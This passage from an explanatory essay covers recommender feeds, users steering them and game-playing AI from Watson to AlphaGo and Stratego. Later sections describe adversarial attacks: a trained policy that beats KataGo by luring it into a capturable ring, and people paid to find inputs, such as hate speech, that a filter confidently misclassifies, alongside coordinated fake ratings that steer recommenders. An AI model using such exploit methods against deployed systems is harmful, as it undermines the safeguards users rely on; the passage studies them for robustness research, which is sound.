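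In the first experiment, 141 people compared X's own feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly, and tried to tell which was ranked by that value. They succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. A second experiment, with 250 people, let users set the weights with sliders. The resulting rankings agreed with X's about which of two posts should come first only about 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance.

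These experiments show that people can recognise a feed ranked by their values, but not that such a feed makes them better off. Recognition also became harder as users adjusted more values at once, although the decline levelled off. The tool only reorders posts that X has already selected, so it cannot add anything that X's ranking left out. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, recommends controls for the whole feed as well as for individual posts, because participants cared about the balance of perspectives. Participants also made trade-offs between values, such as trustworthiness and relevance.

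Another approach reduces the influence of extreme posters without considering users' values. Brady and colleagues tested it in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking programs. For eight weeks around the American election of November 2024, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified feed gave less prominence to people who post extremely often and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

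According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, as it was designed to. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement feed did.

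Users of the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the other participants. This suggests that a company may lose little engagement by making the repair, although a feed built for an experiment may hold attention less well than one a large company has tuned for years. The experiment also lasted only two months and took place on Bluesky, whose users lean left.

Other researchers have tested "bridging" algorithms, which favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a political divide. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which one such algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. But in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which reports four experiments with 7,295 people, a bridging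 algorithm that reduced moral and emotional political content also led people to underestimate how common some of that content was in other people's posts.

### How users steer the system

Users can influence what a feed shows them, without waiting for the company to fix it, by scrolling past things they would enjoy or liking things they don't care about. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user has to think for this to be worthwhile.

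One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm piece is worth 10 to this person and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but the songs keep the person listening twice as long. A system that maximises listening time will play the songs. The person can refuse them, which sacrifices 8 now in order to get 10 instead of 8 in future. If most other listeners are happy with the singer, so that the system plays the songs by default, refusing is worthwhile only for someone whose planning horizon, measured in recommendations, is longer than

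10 / (10 − 8) = 5.

A less patient listener accepts the songs and so serves the system's objective. If the songs were worth 9.5, the required horizon would be 20, but the listener would have less to gain.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. If the effort costs 1, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 to 3.5. The listener no longer has to refuse every song, because the button does some of the work of signalling. But the listener still has to turn down slightly more than half of the songs. Otherwise, playing them would still produce more listening than playing calm music, and the system would continue to do so however clearly the listener had objected. The model assumes that listeners know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the system knows how listeners behave, so real users may find steering harder. (A personal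 agent could take over some of this work.)

People also try to steer each other's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 users said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others would see. Some join organised campaigns to promote authors or creators whose work they believe a platform suppresses.

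Fedorova and colleagues explain when such a campaign can work, using a table of ratings like the one in matrix factorisation. The system learns only the strongest patterns in the table, with each pattern's strength measured by a number called a singular value. Suppose eight readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and two readers do the reverse. The strengths of the two patterns are √8, or about 2.83, and √2, or about 1.41. If the system can detect only patterns stronger than 1.6, it learns nothing about the two readers who like the niche book and will probably recommend the popular one to them.

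Now four of the eight majority readers rate the niche book 0.9, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 1.66, so the system detects it and recommends the niche book to the two people who want it. The four majority readers still get the popular book, because they rated it 1.

In this model the company also benefits from the false ratings, because its recommendations become more accurate and it records more engagement. Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where people log and review books. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But people with worse motives, such as those who run bots or coordinate negative reviews, could use the same technique.

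Strategic behaviour alone does not show that people and machines have different goals. In the paperclip example, the person shared the robot's goals but still chose actions partly for what they would signal to it. But the robot would have acted on a plain statement of what the person wanted, whereas the music system acts on listeners' wishes only when ignoring them would reduce the time they spend listening.

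### Common goals, mixed motives or bad measurement?

The model of the two selves shows why a feed trained on engagement does not fit the definition of common goals. More interesting content increases both session length and welfare, so the user's interests align with the training objective. But making the feed more compulsive reduces welfare by exactly as much as it increases session length. In the example, T and S always add up to 20 as p rises, until the user quits. The user and the system therefore have mixed motives, which are cooperative when engineers improve the content and adversarial when they make the feed harder to leave.

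"A common goal badly measured" could still describe what the company wants, as opposed to the objective it has coded. The phrase fits a company that would switch to a better measure of welfare if it had one. Netflix's search for better proxies suggests that it is fairly close to this, since subscribers who regret the evenings they spend watching may eventually cancel. X also seems to have been correcting a bad measure when it changed its reply predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that bad measurement alone can cause harm, but they deliberately leave profit out of their model, so they do not show that bad measurement is the only cause.

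A company that depends on advertising has more reason to keep using a bad measure. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, fewer people chose to read the articles that matched their ideals. An advertising business would lose income from the lost readers immediately, though greater goodwill might make up for it later. The Bluesky result suggests that the conflict may be smaller than companies fear, at least for toxic political posts.

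A film service that trains on later satisfaction is best described as sharing a goal with its users but measuring it badly, with some conflict over price and advertising. A social feed that earns money from attention and trains on engagement has mixed motives, and bad measurement makes the conflict worse. Better data about users' welfare would help the film service. But a company that only wanted longer sessions could use the same data to find out how compulsive it can make its feed before people leave, so its users need controls that don't depend on the company's goodwill.

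## How machines are built to beat people at games

The goals of a social feed and its user are partly opposed, whereas those of the two players in a game such as chess or Go are completely opposed. The rules determine who has won, so the designer does not need a proxy for success. But the machine must contend with an opponent who will look for the most damaging reply.

### Minimax

Suppose a machine can make move A, B or C, and the opponent then has two possible replies. The table gives the machine's final score for each combination of move and reply.

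| Move | One reply | Other reply | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

Move A is best against an opponent who replies at random, with an average score of 7.5. But an opponent who wants to minimize the machine's score will answer A with the reply that gives the machine only 3. Minimax means choosing the move with the best worst-case score, which here is C, with a guaranteed score of at least 5.

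Minimax can be too cautious. If the opponent finds the more damaging reply with probability r, A is worth 12 − 9r on average and C is worth 6 − r, so A is better as long as r is below 0.75. A designer who expects opponents to make frequent mistakes can therefore do better than minimax, but may do worse if that expectation is wrong.

In a longer game, the machine applies the rule backwards from the end. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, write the value of an unfinished position s as

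v(s) = max over moves a of −v(position after a).

The minus sign is there because the next position is valued from the opponent's side. In principle, this method solves any game in which both players see everything and chance plays no part. But a Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. A program therefore has to ignore most of the legal moves, stop looking ahead at some point and estimate who is winning.

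### How Watson answered a clue

IBM's Watson, the taxonomy's example of adversarial goals, played *Jeopardy!*, a game that fits minimax less well. The host reads a clue to three contestants, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to that contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other two a chance to answer.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson found its answers. One clue asked who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. Watson first analysed the wording to work out what kind of answer was needed. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. This step favoured quantity because no later step could recover an answer it had missed. For about 85 per cent of questions,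 the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.

A quick filter cut the list to about 100. Watson looked for further evidence on each of these, and more than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence. Some compared a passage's wording with the clue's, and others checked places or dates. The two leading candidates for the Andalusian tax collector were Thoreau and Cervantes, and the dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

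Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into one estimate of the chance that its best answer was right. It had learned from old questions with known answers how much weight to give each score.

This confidence estimate matters as much as knowledge. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that each know the answer to 40 per cent of questions. A system that can tell perfectly which of its answers are right can attempt half the questions and get 80 per cent of those correct, while one that cannot tell gets 40 per cent of its attempts correct, however few it makes. Winners of past games typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. By 2010, Watson could attempt 70 per cent of the clues and get about 85 per cent of those right, but in a test that left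 out the race to the buzzer.

Almost nothing in this process depends on an opponent, since the right answer is the same whoever is playing. There are small exceptions, such as when a rival's wrong answer rules out a likely option. If a clue asks for a university in New Jersey and a rival wrongly says Princeton, the answer is almost certainly Rutgers.

### When to buzz and how much to bet

In *Jeopardy!*, opponents mainly affect what a player does with an answer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how Watson's strategy was developed in a simulator that ignored the language of the clues. The simulator represented contestants by a few statistics from about 3,000 past episodes, such as how often they buzzed and how often they were right. Before Watson had faced any former champions, the simulator predicted that it would win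 72 per cent of games against them. Watson won 39 of 55, or 71 per cent.

A player who thinks only about the score should buzz when the answer is more likely right than wrong. But staying silent leaves the clue to the rivals. Let G be the rise in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and L the fall when the rivals are left to play the clue. A wrong answer costs about G + L, because the player loses points and the rivals still get their turn. Buzzing is therefore worthwhile if the chance c of being right satisfies

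c ≥ G / (2G + L).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average contestants, G was about 3.25 percentage points and L about 0.96, so the threshold was 44 per cent. This means a contestant should sometimes buzz with an answer that is probably wrong. Watson used a threshold of about 50 per cent for most of the game, which Tesauro and colleagues thought prudent, partly because its confidence estimates were slightly too high around that level.

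Near the end of a game, the threshold could move much further. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its nearest rival had $13,500, with one ordinary clue left, worth $800. Players cannot bet more than they have in the final round, so a leader with more than twice the next score can guarantee a win. A wrong answer would leave Watson with $27,200, still more than double its rival's score. The rival had to answer correctly to keep a chance of winning, whether Watson was wrong or silent, so Watson had nothing to lose by buzzing with any answer.

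Three hidden clues in each game, called Daily Doubles, let whoever finds one bet on answering it. Watson estimated its chance of winning after a bet as

p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet),

where p is the chance of a right answer and V is the chance of winning the game from the resulting position. A neural network learned V from millions of simulated games. In one game Watson had $11,000, its rivals had $4,200 each, and p was 75 per cent. The best bet was about $9,300. If p had been 45 per cent, it would have been the minimum of $5. Watson bet only $6,700, because its designers had added a penalty for risk. This lowered its estimated chance of winning from 76.6 to 76.4 per cent but greatly reduced the damage from a wrong answer.

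The last round, in which everyone bets in secret on one final clue, comes closest to a pure contest. Suppose the leader has $10,000, the second player has $7,000 and the third is out of contention. The leader usually bets $4,001, so that a right answer wins even if the second player doubles to $14,000. A wrong answer would leave the leader with $5,999, so the second player can bet less than $1,000 and win whenever the leader is wrong. A leader who expects this can bet less than $2,000 and be certain to stay ahead. But then the second player can bet everything and win with a right answer. Every bet has a counter, so a player who bets predictably is at a disadvantage.

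Watson's designers calculated the best reply to the bets that past contestants had made, rather than the ideal mixture of bets, because they expected few opponents to have studied game theory. This carried a risk that minimax avoids, since opponents might bet differently from past contestants. In simulations, the full set of strategies raised Watson's win rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

In February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, perhaps the two best human players ever, in a televised two-game match. Watson scored 77,147, Jennings 24,000 and Rutter 21,600. The practice games are better evidence of Watson's strength, because luck can greatly affect the result of only two games.

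Watson depended on human data throughout. It could practise its betting in simulation, since the rules of betting are fixed, but nobody could simulate the clues. People had to write the texts it searched and the questions it trained on, and play the episodes used to model its opponents.

### AlphaGo

Go has no clues to interpret. Two players take turns to place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and everything is visible to both. AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to make the search manageable. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few of them. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop before the end of the game. Silver and colleagues trained them in three stages:

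1. The policy network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network improved through self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The varied opponents kept it from learning to beat only its latest version. It came to beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games.
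3. The value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. When the researchers had used complete human games instead, the network memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search that ran many imagined continuations of the game. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest value of

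Q + P / (1 + N),

leaving out a constant. Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Say move A has an average of 0.50 after nine tries and a P of 0.6, which gives 0.56. Move B has an average of 0.45 after one try and a P of 0.3, which gives 0.60, so the search tries B next. If B's average is still 0.45 after five tries, its total falls to 0.50 and the search returns to A. This resembles the way a contextual bandit tries out a film it knows little about, except that nobody has to sit through a bad film.

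When a continuation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast play-out to the end of the game. It then updated Q for every move leading to that position. The search chose the opponent's moves by the same rule from the opponent's side, so with enough continuations it would approach minimax play. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

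In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one, according to a history on a University of Alberta course page.

AlphaGo needed human games for more than its initial training. The network trained to imitate people guided the search better than the network trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play trains a network to favour a single move.

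### AlphaGo Zero

The next system, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it only the rules and started it with random moves. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the estimate v of who would win.

The method relies on the fact that a search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. AlphaGo Zero played itself, searching before every move, and recorded how often the search had tried each move (π) and who won in the end (z, which is 1 or −1). Training then made the following quantity as small as possible, along with a penalty on large weights:

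(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first part is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave a move 30 per cent and the search gave it 70 per cent, training pushes the network towards 70. The improved network guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round of training.

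After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people play, and later played new ones more often. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn early.

The 100–0 score overstates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on expert games. This network predicted expert moves better and played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. DeepMind (2017) concluded that the technique was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and the Japanese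 game shogi (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

Self-play was an old idea by then. Gerald Tesauro, who later worked on Watson's strategy, had used it in the 1990s to train his backgammon program, TD-Gammon. Self-play suits two-player contests because the opponent's objective is the machine's own with the sign reversed, so a copy of the machine is a realistic opponent. A copy is a less reliable substitute for a human partner, because two copies with a common goal might settle on a private code, like the reversed one in the cat example, that a person would not understand.

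The method also needs exact rules, a fast simulator and an undisputed winner. A program cannot try millions of treatments on a patient the way it can play millions of games of Go overnight.

### Why hidden information calls for randomness

The value of a move in Go does not depend on what the player would have done in other positions, but how convincing a bet is in poker depends on how the player usually bets.

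Suppose there is $1 in the pot and the machine holds a winning card half the time. Only the machine can see the card. It can bet another $1 or give up the pot. If it bets, the opponent can fold or pay $1 to see the card. The machine always bets with a winning card, so it only has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

- If it never bluffs, the opponent folds whenever it bets. It wins the $1 pot half the time, an average of $0.50.
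- If it always bluffs, the opponent always pays. It wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, which is again $0.50.
- If it bluffs with half its losing cards, it averages $0.75 whether the opponent pays or folds.

The machine does best to bluff with half of its losing cards, chosen at random. This guarantees it $0.75, the most that any strategy can guarantee. A strategy's exploitability is the difference between that amount and what the strategy earns against the opponent who is best at beating it. Exploitability is zero for bluffing with half of losing cards, $0.05 for bluffing with 40 per cent of them, and $0.25 for never bluffing.

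A strategy with zero exploitability is minimax with chance added, and like minimax it doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always folds, the machine would earn $1 by always bluffing, but the safe strategy earns only $0.75. Tesauro and colleagues make the same point about poker players who bluff too much or too little.

In 2017 the program Libratus beat champions at two-player poker, partly by making unusually large bets that were not then part of expert play, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. Machines took longer to succeed at Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank is revealed only when it fights. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The methods that succeeded at poker needed more computation as the amount of hidden information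 grew, which made them unworkable for Stratego.

When information is hidden, simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, just as a player of rock–paper–scissors might learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) prevented this in a program called Ataraxos by pulling it towards random play, strongly at first and more weakly later, and making each change smaller as training went on. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast but then stopped learning, and often became easy to exploit.

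A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos drew many possible arrangements from these guesses, played out its options in each, and adjusted its move probabilities. It then picked a move at random according to those probabilities.

The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier project spent millions without reaching the top human level.

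### Game-playing programs in 2026

Programs have beaten the best people at chess, Go, two-player poker and Stratego, and the methods have become simpler and need less computing power. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game in which players move at the same time and see only the area around their own territory. The program learned from wins and losses alone, without human games, in seven days on four graphics processors. An earlier program by two of the researchers used expert replays and hand-designed rewards, and reached only the top 25.

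The new program came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months of public play. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The program needed help to get started because two players who move at random almost never capture each other's base. The researchers first placed the bases a few squares apart and gradually increased the distance.

These results cover contests between two sides. Generals.io also has team games and free-for-alls, which Straka and colleagues have left for future work. With three or more independent players, a strategy that is safe against any single opponent may fail because two rivals can both act against the machine. Sokota and colleagues also used their method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and achieved record scores. But a program that has learned to read hints from copies of itself may still misunderstand hints from a person.

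### What an opponent changes in the design

A machine can learn from an opponent's past moves, but the opponent may change how they play. Tesauro and colleagues correctly guessed that champions would bet far more on Daily Doubles against Watson than contestants usually did, so they did not rely on the historical record for those bets. Opponents can also deliberately limit what the machine learns during a game. Watson became more accurate within a category as it saw the correct answers, so some strong players chose the most valuable clues first, to give it less chance to learn before those clues came up. Where the game allows it, a machine can avoid both problems by learning from games against itself.

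Designers of a game machine usually have to make its next move hard to predict, whereas designers of a recommender benefit from explaining its suggestions. When several final bets were about equally good, Watson chose among them at random so that contestants who had watched a few games could not work out its rule. The overall strategy does not always have to be secret, and one that works only while it is secret can be exploited by an opponent who works it out. In the card game above, the designers could reveal that the machine bluffs half the time and lose nothing, as long as the opponent cannot tell whether a particular bet is a bluff.

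How often a program wins depends on its opponents. A program that always plays rock has a perfect record against people who always play scissors. Exploitability instead measures how badly a program would do against the opponent best able to beat it. In large games nobody can calculate this exactly, so researchers look for an opponent who can find a weakness. Niemeijer's 20 games were a short test of this kind, and his failure to find a weakness does not prove that there was none. The test also depends on the opponent trying to win, so the researchers paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee.

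These machines typically fail because of a weakness that ordinary opponents never expose, so a long record of wins doesn't rule one out. A program that trains against itself learns most about the positions it tends to reach, and a determined opponent can steer the game into less familiar ones, as people later did against very strong Go programs. A machine built around a model of its opponents, as Watson's betting was, can also fail when they don't play as the model predicts.

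## What people and machines learn from playing against each other

A person and a machine playing against each other cannot produce a joint result, but they can still learn from each other, which is the other condition in the 2019 definition of hybrid intelligence. Go is a good game for studying this learning because records of professional games go back decades and the date when a stronger machine arrived is known.

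### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Their judge was KataGo, a free Go program that is much stronger than any person in ordinary play. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's move was

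100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move).

If the two win rates are 52 and 49 per cent, the move scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves unlike any earlier game in the archive, so a game that leaves known sequences at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty had been slowly declining, because fewer sequences were left untried as the archive of games grew, but it jumped at about the same time. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left novel moves about 0.09 points worse.

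Professionals now study with Go programs, so they might just be reciting machine moves. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of openings are already new by move 21, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 machine moves to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo, so that a copied machine sequence would no longer count as new.

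These tests rule out pure recitation but are weaker at detecting partial copying. A player who plays KataGo's second-ranked move from memory, or another program's top-ranked move, counts as having departed from KataGo. A player can also recite a memorised corner sequence when the rest of the board is new. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

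Playing style has also changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the parts of a board depend on each other. It treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network, in which two parts have a strong link if an extra stone placed at random tends to change KataGo's forecast for both. The network's "tension" is its largest eigenvalue, which rises when many parts depend on each other. Two groups with a link of 0.3 have a tension of 0.3. Adding a separate pair with the same link leaves the tension at 0.3, but three groups that are all linked to one another at 0.3 have a tension of 0.6.

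Since 2016, Go professionals have left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, which makes their play more like that of the programs. General improvement does not explain this, because players leave less unresolved as they rise through the ranks. But the increase began around 2008, when the best programs were still far weaker than professionals, so machines probably account for only part of it. Professionals also make more errors as these complicated fights accumulate, while programs seem not to. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work in which players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns, so after a burst of new moves, play may be becoming standardized again.

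### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the machine's moves were good. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new ideas directly from the chess version of AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list, v. They measure how strongly a position expresses it with v · z, the same calculation that matrix factorisation uses to score a film for a viewer. They compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it considered, and look for a v such that

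v · z (preferred line) ≥ v · z (worse line)

at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists would satisfy these conditions, so they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero and keeps the concept simple.

Most of the resulting concepts were familiar or useless. To find teachable ones, Schut and colleagues looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not express them better than human games did.

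Four grandmasters who held or had held a world title took the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
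| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentages and the average gain both fit 7 of 16.) Together, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 right answers out of 52.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later for a lasting advantage. Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness, but the grandmaster had not seen that doing so mattered here.

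This is encouraging evidence from a very small sample. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With results this mixed, the standard error of the average gain must be at least 0.3 puzzles per concept, not the 0.12 the paper reports. The gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance. A more serious problem is that the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves in general. A comparison group could have settled this by studying AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about other concepts. The test may also have missed some learning, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another.

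The grandmasters in this experiment learned by studying AlphaZero's analysis, much as Go professionals do with KataGo, rather than by playing against it. AlphaZero itself had learned by playing to win. A program built for adversarial play can therefore serve as a tutor without any change to its objective, because the student decides what to use it for.

### How people learned to beat KataGo

Machines can also learn from opponents that expose their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and used KataGo's own network to predict replies when looking ahead. It first faced early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

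The first attacker exploited a quirk in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. After the researchers blocked that exploit, a second attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

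This attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take over an hour, it lost 36 games out of 50. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same idea against several other Go programs. *ResTNet* (2024), which describes an attempted defence, suggests that KataGo misjudges the rings because judging them requires understanding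 a large part of the board, although people recognise them easily.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where such an attack was under way. The original attacker then almost never won, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and repairing KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won when the defended program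 examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of ring. A separate attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program playing copies of itself may never have a reason to build these rings.

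The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. In those nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo. Blocking a known attack took relatively little computing, but each repair stopped too few similar attacks.

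The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so it is uncertain how vulnerable today's KataGo is. The project has added experimental support for training transformers (KataGo release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026), but the 2024 results suggest that this alone will not remove the weakness.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone advantage, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). After losing the first game heavily, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during its opponent's turns, while Shin had five hours.

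News reports say the best player in the world won by carefully defending a lead, and they do not mention a ring. That player needed a two-stone handicap to win this way. But a weaker player who knew the ring attack had beaten an older KataGo after giving it nine stones, so a single rating cannot describe both results.

### Paying people to find a classifier's mistakes

Designers can also choose to set people against machines. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) is about cases where a classifier is confident but wrong. Ordinary checks tend to miss these errors because a random sample contains few of them, and a search for cases where the classifier is unsure excludes them.

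They therefore challenged people to find examples that the classifier would get wrong, and paid them more for larger errors. Someone might look for a page of hate speech that a filter would confidently pass as harmless. People found more errors than standard methods did, and many more that the classifier had made with confidence. The errors often belonged to whole areas that the classifier had missed, rather than being isolated cases.

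Suppose a filter is confidently wrong about one page in 1,000. A checker who reads pages at random will need to read 1,000 on average to find one such error. If a person who sets out to fool the filter succeeds once in five attempts, they will need only five attempts on average. But the filter's 20 per cent error rate on that person's pages doesn't measure how often it fails in normal use.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of contest into a cycle in *Adversarial NLI*. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932, two years late" implies that it was due to open in 1930. Crowd workers received a text and one of the three answers, and wrote a statement that fitted the answer but that they hoped the model would misjudge. When the model gave a different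 answer, other people checked whether the writer was right. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and began another round.

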